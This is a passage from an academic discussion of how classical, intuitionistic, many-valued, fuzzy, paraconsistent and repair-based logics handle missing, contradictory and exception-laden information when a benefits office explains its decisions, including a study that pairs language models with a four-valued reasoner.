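In the two larger studies, people got most of the questions wrong, even though the statements were in plain English with nonsense words or letters and a short introduction explained the format. Some of the errors may be due to the participants, since everyone got the same pay and several rushed. The nonsense words also made the tasks harder than a letter about one's own income would be. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an applicant can check a decision just because the office has attached the proof.

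The study with 173 participants also shows that people's preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. Experts' preferences vary too. In interviews for *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics found a proof optimised for size easier in one task and a more detailed proof easier in another. For an office, the most important question is whether a proof helps people more than a minimal set alone does. Alrabbaa and colleagues expect a larger effect in that comparison but left it for future work.

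### Writing the exceptions into the premises

In *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, Wehr (2015) defends classical logic. He formalises arguments about issues such as assisted suicide and a wrongful murder conviction, and claims that classical first-order logic is enough for all of them. He also answers objections that Gordon published in 1988, including that in classical logic "No additional information can cause conclusions to be modified or withdrawn". Wehr replies that the objection should be to the theories people write in classical logic rather than to the logic itself, because a theory can describe a rule's exceptions.

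Wehr gives the example of a forensic expert who testifies that a car was travelling at 75 miles an hour or more. Wehr's prosecutor assumes only that *this* testimony implies *this* speed. She doesn't rely on the absurd premise that experts are always right, which critics of classical logic suppose she needs. If challenged, she replaces her assumption with a longer proof from the length of the skid marks, the friction of the tyres and the weight of the car. Wehr believes that any solid piece of everyday reasoning can be expanded like this, given enough effort and perhaps some creativity.

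The benefit is that weak points become visible. In variant A, an office could let f stand for "nothing on file shows that she is a student" and add the premises f and f → ¬s. The grant now follows, and f → ¬s appears in its minimal set, so an auditor can see it and object that some students never tell the office. If she later sends a student card, f becomes false and the office has to delete it, so the grant no longer follows. The logic is still monotonic, because the office has replaced a premise and not just added one. But if the office learns from someone else that she is a student while the file still shows nothing, its premises contradict each other.

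Each new exception means rewriting the old rule, because adding another rule can't cancel the old one's conclusions. Each exception also adds a fact that somebody must establish before the office can pay. With ten exceptions, an ordinary applicant has to show ten times that she is not a special case, or the office has to adopt ten assumptions like f → ¬s, each of which is false of somebody. Wehr calls this work very difficult. He recommends it for contentious and important issues when there is plenty of time, and he wants a proof for one case, not a theory that covers all cases. Those conditions fit an appeal reasonably well, but not an office that has to decide thousands of routine applications by the same rule.

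## Excluded middle: constructive and many-valued logics

An office can sometimes decide a case without knowing every fact. In variant A, classical logic yields the travel refund (t) in four lines, although nobody at the office knows whether the applicant is a student:

1. s → t (premise)
2. ¬s → t (premise)
3. s ∨ ¬s (excluded middle)
4. t (from lines 1 to 3, by cases)

Line 3 is an instance of "p or not p", so it needs no premise. The minimal set for t consists of the two rules and no facts about the applicant, so the same proof works for everybody. The office can write to her: "You get the refund whether or not you are a student." Most applicants would be satisfied with that explanation, but constructive logicians reject line 3, and it also fails in several many-valued logics.

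### Why intuitionistic logic stops at "not not t"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, "p or q" in intuitionistic logic means that someone has a proof of p or a proof of q. On this reading, line 3 means that the office has established either that she is a student or that she isn't, but the office has established neither.

Reasoning by cases is not the problem. Pearce points out that even constructive logic accepts the step from "p leads to r" and "q leads to r" to "p or q leads to r". An intuitionistic program can therefore derive (s ∨ ¬s) → t and report that s ∨ ¬s is the only thing missing. Without it, the program reaches a weaker conclusion:

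1. Suppose ¬t.
2. If s held, the first rule would give t, which contradicts line 1. Therefore ¬s.
3. From ¬s, the second rule gives t, which contradicts line 1 again.
4. The supposition is impossible, so ¬¬t.

Classical logic lets you infer t from ¬¬t, but intuitionistic logic doesn't, because a proof that ¬t leads to a contradiction is not a proof of t.

No cleverer proof would reach t either, as a model shows. Saul Kripke's models for intuitionistic logic consist of stages, and whatever someone has established at one stage stays established at later ones. Take two stages, the file today and the file after a student card arrives:

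| | Today | After the card arrives |
|---|---|---|
| s (student) | Not established | Established |
| t (refund) | Not established | Established |

"If p then q" holds at a stage if, at that stage and every later one, q is established whenever p is. The first rule holds today because the only stage with s also has t. "Not p" holds at a stage if p is not established at that stage or any later one. Nothing on file today shows that she is a student, but ¬s doesn't hold today because s is established at a later stage. The second rule therefore holds without ever applying. Both rules hold today, but t does not.

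The loss is smaller than it looks. By a theorem that Valery Glivenko proved in 1929, whenever classical propositional logic proves a statement, intuitionistic logic proves its double negation. An office could therefore pay whenever its program derives ¬¬t, and record separately whether the program also derived t. It would pay the same people as under classical logic, but its records would distinguish grants with a known ground from grants without one. (The theorem does not extend to statements about "all" and "some".)

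The strict reading of "or" also has a benefit called the disjunction property. If intuitionistic logic proves "p or q" without premises, it proves p or it proves q. The same is true if the premises are plain facts and rules that each conclude a single letter, as in the allowance case. Similarly, if intuitionistic arithmetic proves that some number has a feature, it also proves that a particular number, called a witness, has it.

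Suppose an applicant's three payslips can't all be correct, because they add up to more than her employer paid. Classical logic lets a program infer that at least one payslip is wrong, but intuitionistic logic lets it infer only that they are not all correct. Under intuitionistic logic, the program therefore can't write "one of your payslips is wrong" until it can identify which one. The applicant would probably find a letter that identifies the wrong payslip more useful than one that only says there is one.

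### Does it matter which ground applies?

L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, objected that mathematicians had extended excluded middle from finite situations to infinite collections without justification. *Intuitionistic logic and antirealism* (Pagin, 1998) outlines a broader argument by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett holds that people must be able to show in their use of language that they know what a sentence means, and he concludes that meaning can't in general consist in conditions that make every sentence either true or false.

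Neither argument is strong in the refund case, because enrolment is a finite matter that somebody can check. Even a constructive mathematician accepts "n is prime or n is not prime", since trying the possible divisors settles it. By the same standard, an office with a reliable way to find out who is a student may add s ∨ ¬s as a premise, and t then follows before anyone makes the phone call. The premise also appears in the minimal set, which excluded middle never does in classical logic, so an auditor can ask whether the office has such a method.

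The case for paying her straight away is that she is owed the refund on either ground, and nothing she could send would change the result. Asking takes her time and makes her disclose something the office doesn't need to know. The proof also has the simplicity Cabalar and Pearce ask for, since each case takes one step.

The constructive requirement to name the ground makes more sense after the office has paid. If a court strikes down one of the rules, an office that paid "either way" can't tell which payments depended on it. The proof also assumes that "student" means the same in both rules. If two departments wrote them, a woman on leave from her course might not count as a student under one rule or as a non-student under the other, so she would qualify under neither. An official would discover this if required to name the ground, but not by relying on s ∨ ¬s.

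Law has many such gaps and overlaps. In *Intuitionistic Logic and Legal Ontologies*, Haeusler, de Paiva and Rademaker recommend an intuitionistic description logic for legal knowledge, and note that consistency is harder to maintain when more than one legal system can judge a case. In later work, *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018), the individuals the logic describes are valid legal statements. Intuitionistic negation suits this subject because sometimes neither a statement nor its opposite is valid law.

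For the refund, "either way" seems a good enough reason, provided that both rules use the same definition and lead to the same payment. But if an applicant would be refused for one reason if she is a student and for another if she is not, the office should print both reasons, because she knows whether she is a student and can contest the reason that applies to her.

### Here-and-there logic

An intermediate logic is at least as strong as intuitionistic logic and no stronger than classical logic. Cabalar, Fandinno and colleagues explain in *On the Properties of Atom Definability and Well-Supportedness in Logic Programming* that the strongest one short of classical logic is here-and-there logic (HT). Its models have two worlds, "here" and "there", and whatever is true here is also true there. Logicians write such a model as ⟨H, T⟩, where H contains the atoms true here and T contains those true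 there. If H and T are the same, the model behaves classically.

The two-stage model above is an HT model, ⟨∅, {s, t}⟩, in which neither letter is true at the "here" stage and both are true at the "there" stage. So the refund inference fails in HT. It also fails in every other non-classical intermediate logic, because they are all weaker than HT. *Interpolable Formulas in Equilibrium Logic and Answer Set Programming* (2014) presents HT as intuitionistic logic plus one axiom, due to Hosoi, which can be written p ∨ (p → q) ∨ ¬q. Even with this axiom, the program can derive only that the applicant's refund can't be ruled out.

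HT does contain a weaker principle, ¬p ∨ ¬¬p, because the truth of a negated statement depends only on the world "there". Intuitionistic logic lacks it, since today's file might lead to one later stage where the applicant is a student and another where she isn't. If the office wrote the student rule as ¬¬s → t, HT would yield the refund by cases, but intuitionistic logic still would not. The refund would then depend on a double negation that hardly any statute contains.

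HT matters in practice because answer set programming is based on equilibrium logic, which selects certain HT models. Pearce uses a small answer set program to show that adding excluded middle can change a program's solutions. In an office version of his example, the rules are "if she is a student, send form Q" and "if she is not, send form R", and nothing on file says whether she is a student. The only solution is to send form R. Adding "she is a student or she is not" creates a second solution, in which she is a student and gets form Q.

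The applicant may want to know why the program didn't conclude that she is entitled. Eiter and Geibinger's *A Sequent Calculus for Answer Set Entailment* describes a proof system that includes rules by Oetsch and Tompits for proving that a conclusion does *not* follow in HT. An office could therefore support "we can't yet confirm your refund" with either a derivation or the countermodel. The countermodel is probably easier to put into a letter.

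### A third value for missing information

Another way to handle missing information is to add a truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* describes strong Kleene logic, in which a statement has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. Stephen Kleene introduced ½ for computations that give no output, and an office can use it for facts that the file doesn't settle. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and the value of ¬p is 1 minus the value of p. A conclusion follows if it has the value 1 whenever all the premises do.

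With these rules, the office can tell which gaps matter. The condition for the allowance is l ∧ (¬s ∨ c). For a woman with a low income and a child, it has the value 1 even if her study status is ½, so the office can pay her without asking about her studies. If c is also ½, the condition is ½, and the office can reply that the case is undecided instead of refusing the allowance. In weak Kleene logic, any gap makes the whole statement undetermined, so even the woman with a child would have to wait.

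Excluded middle fails in strong Kleene logic, because s ∨ ¬s has the value ½ when s does. Whether the refund inference also fails depends on the conditional. The material conditional treats "if p then q" as ¬p ∨ q. Jan Łukasiewicz, who published the first three-valued logic in 1920, used a conditional that is also true when both parts are ½. HT, also known as Gödel's three-valued logic according to *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009), has a third conditional and its own negation. In HT, ½ means "true there but not here".

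The table covers every case in which t is not fully true. Each cell gives the values of s → t and ¬s → t, in that order. A row where both values are 1 refutes the inference.

| s | t | Strong Kleene, material conditional | Łukasiewicz | HT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½, 1 | ½, 1 | ½, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½, ½ | **1, 1** | **1, 1** |
| ½ | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| 0 | ½ | 1, ½ | 1, ½ | 1, ½ |
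| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The inference holds in strong Kleene logic, where no row has two 1s, and fails in the other two when s and t are both ½. The Kleene result is of limited help, though, because when her status is ½, both rules can have the value 1 only if t does too. Asserting that both rules are true of her therefore assumes the refund, so the rules hardly explain it.

The same conditional causes a wider problem. As *Many-Valued Logics* notes, strong Kleene logic has no logical truths, while Łukasiewicz's has some. In Kleene's logic, even "if she is a student, she is a student" has the value ½ when nobody knows. A rule in a statute should hold whatever the file contains, which favours Łukasiewicz's conditional, but then the refund doesn't follow. This is what the office could tell the applicant in variant A:

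| Logic | What follows | A letter it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | t | "You get the refund whether or not you are a student." |
| Intuitionistic, HT | ¬¬t | "Our rules rule out a refusal, but we have not established which of them applies to you." |
| Strong Kleene, material conditional | t, if both rules have the value 1 | "You get the refund, provided that both rules are true in your case." |
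| Łukasiewicz | Not t | "Your refund is undecided because we don't know whether you are a student." |

Many offices already use strong Kleene logic, because SQL, the standard database query language, applies it to missing values. A query for everyone who is a student or is not a student gives the woman in variant A the value ½. SQL returns only people with the value 1, so the payment list omits her, and she receives neither a refusal nor a reason.

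Database researchers use a remedy similar to "either way" reasoning. They treat a database with gaps as a set of possible complete databases and look for certain answers, which are true in all of them. According to *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020), SQL's own method misses some certain answers and returns some that aren't certain. The refund was missed because Kleene's tables determine the value of a compound statement only from the values of its parts. They therefore treat "student or non-student" like any other pair of unknowns, although one of the two must be true.

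The marker for a missing value can also hide what is missing. *Time to Move on* (2026) cites a survey that found 23 ways in which database practitioners use the marker, and argues for query languages without it. Two-valued logic can express every query that SQL expresses with three values. The drafter would then have to write "study status is missing" as a separate condition, which an auditor could read. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) describes an earlier proposal to add a fourth value instead, "sometimes", for conditions that are true under some ways of filling in the missing values and false under others. With it, an office could at least write "this depends on your status".

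### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logics allow any truth value from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* presents them as models of reasoning with vague statements, such as "Petr is young". The allowance rule contains vague terms too. Suppose "her income is low" is true to degree 0.8 and, because she shares custody, "she cares for a child" is true to degree 0.7. She is a student, so her claim depends on both. If the rule is fully true, "she is entitled" is at least as true as the conjunction of the two conditions.

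This adds something to the explanation. The office can tell her how close she came and which condition was weaker, and a small change in her income need not flip the result. But fuzzy logics combine conditions in different ways:

| Way of combining 0.8 and 0.7 | Result | Decision if the office pays from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The lower value | 0.7 | Pay |
| The product | 0.56 | Refuse |
| Łukasiewicz: the sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.5 | Refuse |

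The advice to her also depends on the method. If the office takes the lower value, proof of a still lower income changes nothing, whereas under the other two methods it raises her result. The logic doesn't explain why the office chose one method, why it pays at 0.6 and above, or where the 0.8 came from. Each of these choices needs its own justification, and she could reasonably contest any of them. Logical consequence doesn't justify them either, because in these logics it guarantees only that fully true premises lead to a fully true conclusion.

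Degrees of truth also don't suit variant A, where the problem is ignorance, not vagueness. Given both refund rules, Łukasiewicz's logic guarantees that t is at least as true as s and at least as true as ¬s, and so true to degree 0.5 or more. A degree of 0.5 would not justify paying half the refund, because she either is a student or is not, and the rules entitle her to the full refund in both cases.

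## Contradictory information: paraconsistent logics and consistent repairs

In variant D, one register lists the applicant as a student (s) and another as a non-student (¬s). Suppose the office copies both entries into its file and runs a classical program on the file. Let q stand for "the applicant owns a yacht".

1. s (premise, from the first register)
2. s ∨ q (from line 1, because "p or q" follows from p)
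3. q (from line 2 and the second register's ¬s)

Line 3 follows by disjunctive syllogism, the rule that "p or q" and "not p" together yield q. The proof works for any statement q, so a contradiction entails every statement, a result called the principle of explosion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after C. I. Lewis. The first step looks harmless, since "s or q" can hardly be false if s is true. The Cologne School therefore rejected the second step, disjunctive syllogism, in the late fifteenth century, as do many modern logics that avoid explosion. Disjunctive syllogism assumes that ¬s rules out s and leaves only q. But if the file also contains s, "s or q" may be true because of s, and we learn nothing about q.

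The logics of missing information don't prevent q from following from s and ¬s. Both steps are valid in intuitionistic logic. In strong Kleene logic, s and ¬s never both have the value 1, so there is no case in which the premises are true and q is not.

Explosion ruins explanations as well as decisions. Substituting e for q gives a valid proof that the applicant is entitled to the allowance, and substituting ¬e gives an equally valid proof that she isn't. The set {s, ¬s} is a minimal entailing set for both conclusions, so the office could give the same explanation for granting the allowance or refusing it. If the office keeps all its applicants in one database, the contradiction about this applicant also entails that her neighbour, whose records are in order, must repay last year's allowance, and an auditor who checks that proof line by line will find no mistake.

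### A truth value for "both"

A paraconsistent logic is a logic without explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement. In LP, the "logic of paradox" that Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be true, false or both. The tables for "and", "or" and "not" are those of strong Kleene logic, but the middle value means "both true and false". A conclusion follows if it is true or both whenever every premise is true or both. If s is both and q is simply false, then ¬s is also both, so s and ¬s together do not entail q.

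Priest thinks that some contradictions are true, such as the one that follows from "this sentence is false", but hardly anyone would say this of a contradiction about enrolment. Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic (1977) has a more modest reading that suits an office better. Its values describe the information a computer has received from its sources about a statement: only that it is true (T), only that it is false (F), both (B), or neither (N).

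*Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2024) gives the conditions under which compound statements are true or false. Since truth and falsity no longer exclude each other, we have to check each separately. Negation swaps truth and falsity, so ¬p is B if p is B, and N if p is N. "p and q" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one is false. "p or q" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false.

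| p ∧ q | q: T | q: B | q: N | q: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p: T** | T | B | N | F |
| **p: B** | B | B | F | F |
| **p: N** | N | F | N | F |
| **p: F** | F | F | F | F |

| p ∨ q | q: T | q: B | q: N | q: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p: T** | T | T | T | T |
| **p: B** | T | B | T | B |
| **p: N** | T | T | N | N |
| **p: F** | T | B | N | F |

The odd-looking entry is B ∧ N = F. If p has value B and q has value N, some source has denied p, which makes p ∧ q false, and no source has asserted q, so nothing makes p ∧ q true. Deleting the rows and columns for N leaves the tables of LP.

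### What the office can still conclude

In variant D, s has the value B and the yacht no longer follows. Unfortunately, neither does the allowance if the office reads its rule as a material conditional (¬p ∨ q). Suppose l is true, s is both, and c and e are false. Then the condition l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) is both, and so is its negation, which makes the whole rule at least true although e is false. So e does not follow, even though the second register supplies the ¬s that the rule requires.

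With the material conditional, p → q means ¬p ∨ q, and modus ponens is the inference from p and ¬p ∨ q to q. This is a form of disjunctive syllogism, so any logic that rejects one of these rules must reject the other.

The loss also affects people whose records are in order. Variant A contains no contradiction, but LP still allows s to be both true and false. If it is, and t is false, both refund rules are at least true, so the travel refund doesn't follow. The inference fails even though excluded middle holds in LP, where s ∨ ¬s is always at least true. Even in variant B, where the office has an undisputed record that the applicant is a student and a rule that students get the refund, LP doesn't yield the refund.

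Bienvenu and colleagues avoid this by using a different conditional, the internal conditional, which holds if the conclusion is at least true whenever the condition is. Modus ponens then works by definition.

| Logic and conditional | Allowance (e) in D | Refund (t) in D | Refund (t) in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Follows, as does everything | Follows, as does everything | Follows |
| LP or Belnap, material | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
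| LP, internal | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Belnap, internal | Follows | Follows | Doesn't follow |

The last row fails in variant A because, in Belnap's logic, there may be no information about s from any source, and then neither rule applies.

The drawback of the internal conditional is that it hides the conflict. Bienvenu and colleagues let users ask whether a statement is *exactly* true, meaning that the file supports it and contains no evidence against it. In variant D, the answer for s is correctly "both", but the answer for e is "exactly true", because no rule leads to ¬e. The contradiction about her studies doesn't affect the answer about the allowance, even though the allowance depends on them. An official who asked only about the allowance would pay her without learning that one register contradicts the payment. If the drafter added a rule for refusals (s ∧ ¬c → ¬e) and the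 file recorded that she has no child, e would come out as "both" and the official would notice the conflict.

Queries about exact values are still useful for cleaning up records. In a university example, Bienvenu and colleagues use them to find a logic course that the database lists as both obligatory and graduate-level, which its rules forbid, and another course whose type nobody has entered. An office could similarly list every applicant with a contested student status. Four-valued logic adds less without such queries. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for a large class of description logics, ordinary queries under four-valued logic return the same answers as classical logic would if every rule of the form "no A is a B" were deleted.

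Drafters also have to learn that two wordings of a rule can be equivalent in classical logic but differ in four-valued logic. In the university example, Ann is an associate professor and heads a chair, which only full professors may do, and no full professor is an associate professor. In classical logic everything follows from this, including that Ann is a course. In four-valued logic it follows only that she both is and is not an associate professor, which may just mean that her promotion hasn't gone through yet. This holds if the rule is worded "every full professor is a non-associate". If it is written as a strict prohibition, "nothing is both a full and an associate professor", the file has no model and everything follows again. A drafter can use the first wording to tolerate conflicts about rank and the second to forbid that anyone be both a professor and a course.

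### Recovering the lost inferences

Disjunctive syllogism is harmless as long as the statement it eliminates isn't contested. Two families of logic build on this observation.

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa began to develop the first in the 1960s, and its members are now known as logics of formal inconsistency. They add the symbol ∘ to the language, and ∘p means "p is consistent". The premises p and ¬p don't entail everything, but p, ¬p and ∘p together do. If the office adds ∘s in variant A, it regains disjunctive syllogism for s, and the refund follows even from rules written as disjunctions. The premise ∘s also appears in the minimal set, so an auditor can ask why the office trusts its information about enrolment. In variant D the office would have to leave out ∘s, or explosion would return. The drawback is that somebody must decide for each statement whether to trust it.

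Priest's *minimally inconsistent LP* makes that decision automatically. It uses only the models of the premises in which as few statements as possible are both true and false. If the premises are consistent, these models contain no contradictions, so everything that follows classically also follows here. The refund can again be derived in variant A, and so can the student's refund in variant B.

In variant D, though, s has to be both, and neither the allowance nor the refund follows. This unfortunately makes the logic nonmonotonic. The program concludes that a student is entitled to the refund, but withdraws that conclusion when a second register lists her as a non-student, even though non-students are entitled to the refund too. Explanations also become harder to check, because the office has to give a few premises and also state that nothing else in the file makes them contested.

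### Keeping classical logic and repairing the data

Database researchers mostly keep classical logic instead, assume that the rules are right and the data may be wrong, and reason from the consistent parts of the data. A repair is a maximal subset of the data that is consistent with the rules. Variant D has two repairs, {l, s} and {l, ¬s}. The program works out what would follow if one entry or the other were wrong, without deleting anything from the registers.

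*Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) describes three standards for accepting an answer:

- A **brave** answer follows from at least one repair.
- An **AR** answer follows from every repair.
- An **IAR** answer follows from the intersection of all repairs, which contains only the data that no conflict touches.

Every IAR answer is an AR answer, and every AR answer is a brave one. In variant D the intersection is {l}.

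| Statement | From {l, s} | From {l, ¬s} | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (l) | Yes | Yes | IAR |
| Travel refund (t) | Yes | Yes | IAR |
| Student (s) | Yes | No | Brave |
| Not a student (¬s) | No | Yes | Brave |
| Entitled to the allowance (e) | No | Yes | Brave |
| Not entitled (¬e) | No | No | None |

The refund holds in every repair. It is also an IAR answer, because in classical logic the two refund rules entail t without any data. Many databases can't express this and instead store "non-student" as a separate label that excludes "student". In such a database the refund is an AR answer but not an IAR answer, because the intersection of the repairs contains neither label.

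Brave answers can contradict each other, as s and ¬s do here, so they are a reason to investigate a case but a poor basis for payment. AR seems the natural standard for a decision, since it guarantees that the decision is right whichever entry is wrong, as long as the error lies within the conflict. However, AR answers can be slow to compute. Thirty independent conflicts produce over a billion repairs. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) summarises results showing that AR answers are coNP-hard even in languages where ordinary queries take polynomial time, so a fast general method is unlikely. By contrast, Bienvenu and colleagues show that their four-valued queries take time polynomial in the size of the data for the simpler description logics.

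Repairs also depend on the rules being right. If the drafter had written the allowance and its exception as separate strict rules, even accurate records for a poor student would contradict them, and each repair would discard either her low income or her enrolment. The program would treat her data as faulty when the fault is the missing exception in the allowance rule.

To get from a brave answer to a decision, an office can rank its sources. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) proposes a rule language for specifying such rankings. If the office prefers the second register, only the repair {l, ¬s} counts and the allowance becomes an AR answer. If it prefers the first, the applicant is in the same position as the student in variant B. In *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, Kampik and Gabbay give the example of two witnesses with conflicting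 statements. In one legal setting it may be right to dismiss both statements, and in another to choose between them by context or by details such as their source or date. The logic can't determine which setting the office is in, so the ranking needs its own justification, but the applicant can at least see and dispute it.

### Explaining an answer drawn from conflicting data

The minimal sets of classical logic carry over, except that they must now be consistent. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) defines a cause of an answer as a minimal part of the data that is consistent with the rules and, together with them, entails the answer. The allowance has one cause, {l, ¬s}, and a refusal has none, so the consistency requirement removes the absurd proofs that explosion allowed.

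A single cause explains a brave answer. An IAR answer has a cause that contains no contested data, so explaining it is as simple as in a consistent file. An AR answer may need several causes, so that every repair contains at least one. To explain why the allowance is *not* an AR answer, the office can cite the entry s, which contradicts the allowance's only cause.

Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, object that such sets omit the reasoning steps and often part of the conflict. In their example, a database records that Victor teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. But it also lists him as a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. A set-based explanation leaves out that Victor also teaches the undergraduate course,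 which makes him a lecturer. Lecturers can't be teaching assistants either, so this casts doubt on the claim that he is one.

Their alternative is a dialogue between a proponent, who defends an answer, and an opponent, who attacks it with every available counterargument. The program records the exchange as a tree that shows each inference and each attack. In Victor's case, the proponent argues that he is a researcher, the opponent replies that he is an assistant, and the proponent answers that he is a lecturer. The opponent has no further reply and concedes. But the claim that Victor is an assistant is equally defensible, so the system reports only that he is *possibly* a researcher.

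Ho and Schlobach match each kind of answer to a kind of tree. For a brave answer, the proponent must be able to counter every attack without relying on facts that contradict one another. For an IAR answer, the tree must also be finite. In variant D, the proponent defends the allowance with the second register, the opponent attacks with the first, and the proponent can only cite the second again. This exchange can go on forever, so the allowance is a brave answer but not an IAR one. A reader can easily see from this why the office hasn't decided.

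For an AR answer, no argument of the opponent may belong to a set of arguments that can defend itself. This condition appears too strict. In the travel refund example, using the database with separate labels, the proponent argues that the applicant is a student and so gets the refund. The opponent replies that she is a non-student, and this argument can defend itself. The condition therefore rejects the refund, although it follows from both repairs. The dialogue treats the opponent's argument as an objection, even though it also leads to the refund. An explanation by cases, with one cause for each repair, handles this better.

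The method also requires that the program can build every argument in finitely many steps, which circular rules may prevent. Ho and Schlobach consider their dialogues more intuitive than earlier explanations but have not yet tested this with people.

*ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) extends abduction, the search for missing premises, to conflicting data. In its example, a patient is in a coma and two devices disagree on whether his glucose level is high or low. Under the paper's rules, an insulin overdose would explain the coma only if the level is high. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, would explain it in combination with any glycaemic crisis, which the patient has whether the level is high or low. Both explanations meet the brave standard, which requires an explanation to work in at least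 one repair, but only ketoacidosis meets the AR standard, which requires it to work in every repair. A cautious doctor should therefore look into ketoacidosis first.

In variant D, the office can use the same method to find out what evidence would help the applicant. She could prove that she cares for a child, because e then follows from both repairs. Another document showing that she is not a student would change nothing, since ¬s is already on file and the first register still contradicts it. The office can write: "Our records disagree about whether you are a student. If you care for a child, we can pay you, whichever record is correct."

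Haak and colleagues call a hypothesis like this one *conflict-confining*, because it adds no new conflict to the data. Earlier methods look for facts to remove, such as the first register's entry, but Haak and colleagues point out that sometimes only an addition will work. Their results concern computational complexity, which varies widely. In DL-Lite, a family of simple description logics, it is easy to check whether any AR hypothesis exists, but the problem becomes coNP-complete if the hypothesis may use only a given vocabulary. That restriction matters to an office, which can ask only for facts that applicants can prove.

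They also found that a set of added facts can be enough for an AR answer, stop being enough when someone adds another fact, and be enough again after one more. So an applicant can lose an answer she already had by sending another document that contradicts an earlier one.

### Consulting a language model

The methods described so far detect a conflict only if both sides are in the data or follow from them. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, look for conflicts with outside knowledge by attaching a language model to a paraconsistent reasoner. For each simple statement, the program asks the model twice, once to verify the statement and once to refute it. Together, the two replies give one of the four values of Belnap's logic: verified only, refuted only, both, or neither. The program stores this value so that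 it can't change halfway through a proof.

The questioning method was tested on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. The test used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, and half of the answers were correct. For comparison, the models also judged each pair by answering a single true-or-false question.

| Larger models | Macro-F1, two questions | Macro-F1, one question | Share of pairs judged, two questions |
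|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.70 | 0.63 | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 58% |

Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to true and false statements. It rose by about 6 points on average over all six models, but the program took two to three times as long and gave no verdict on more than 40 per cent of the pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the score leaves out these pairs, while the single question had to cover all of them. The reasons for withholding a verdict are still informative, since the models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the statements, a contradiction that a single question would have hidden.

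Allen and colleagues then built a knowledge base on the safety of medicines and deliberately included some false rules, such as one that classes a group of sedatives as non-addictive. The program derived another 712 statements from 228 and found 92 contradictions between these conclusions and the language model's replies. For example, the rules classed all 25 opioids as non-addictive, while the model classed them as addictive. A classical program would have derived every statement from the first of these contradictions, but the paraconsistent one isolated them and could list exactly which conclusions were in dispute. The run took less than 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model.

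The guarantee in the paper's title covers only the reasoning, so the model's replies may still be wrong. The method is also better suited to checking an office's rules than facts about its applicants. A language model may well be able to detect that a rule misstates the law, but it has no information about whether a particular woman is enrolled, so it should neither verify nor refute that she is.

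### A warning or a decision

Bienvenu and colleagues prove that four-valued logic and repairs can't substitute for each other, so four-valued logic isn't a way to get the results of repairs with less computation. In their simplest example, the rules make a category impossible by requiring its members to be both A and not A. The rules also state that no member of the category is a B, and the data list someone as a member and as a B. The only repair discards the membership entry and keeps B, so B is an IAR answer. In four-valued logic, by contrast, B is contested and the membership entry is exactly true. They show that the mismatch remains even if the rules contain no impossible categories.

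With Belnap's logic, the office in variant D can see directly that the woman's student status is contested, and it should tell her, since she may know which register is wrong. But the logic gives no reliable decision about the allowance. With the material conditional nothing follows, and with the internal one the allowance follows without any sign that it rests on a disputed entry. Repairs give her the refund at once, on grounds that hold whichever register is wrong, and correctly classify the allowance as possible but not established. But repairs alone don't indicate the conflict. A program that reports only AR answers would pay the refund and leave out the allowance without telling her why.

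Repairs are therefore the better basis for decisions, provided that the office also reports the conflicts that affect each case. Printing the conflict takes little extra work, because the program needs it to construct the repairs anyway. The allowance remains undecided until somebody corrects a register, justifies preferring one register, or finds out about a child. Refusing the allowance in the meantime would be even harder to defend than granting it, because the grant follows from one of the repairs and the refusal from neither.

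## Rules with exceptions: nonmonotonic logics

Repairs help when the data may be wrong, but in variants A to C the data are consistent. The difficulty is the allowance rule, which should cover people on a low income, with an exception for most students. Under the classical version of the rule, the applicant got nothing until somebody established that no exception applied to her.

Most offices would expect to pay in variant A, where the file contains only l, and to refuse in variant B, where it contains l and s. If the rules stay the same and e follows in A but not in B, adding s has removed a conclusion. So any logic that gives both results without anyone otherwise editing the premises has to be nonmonotonic.

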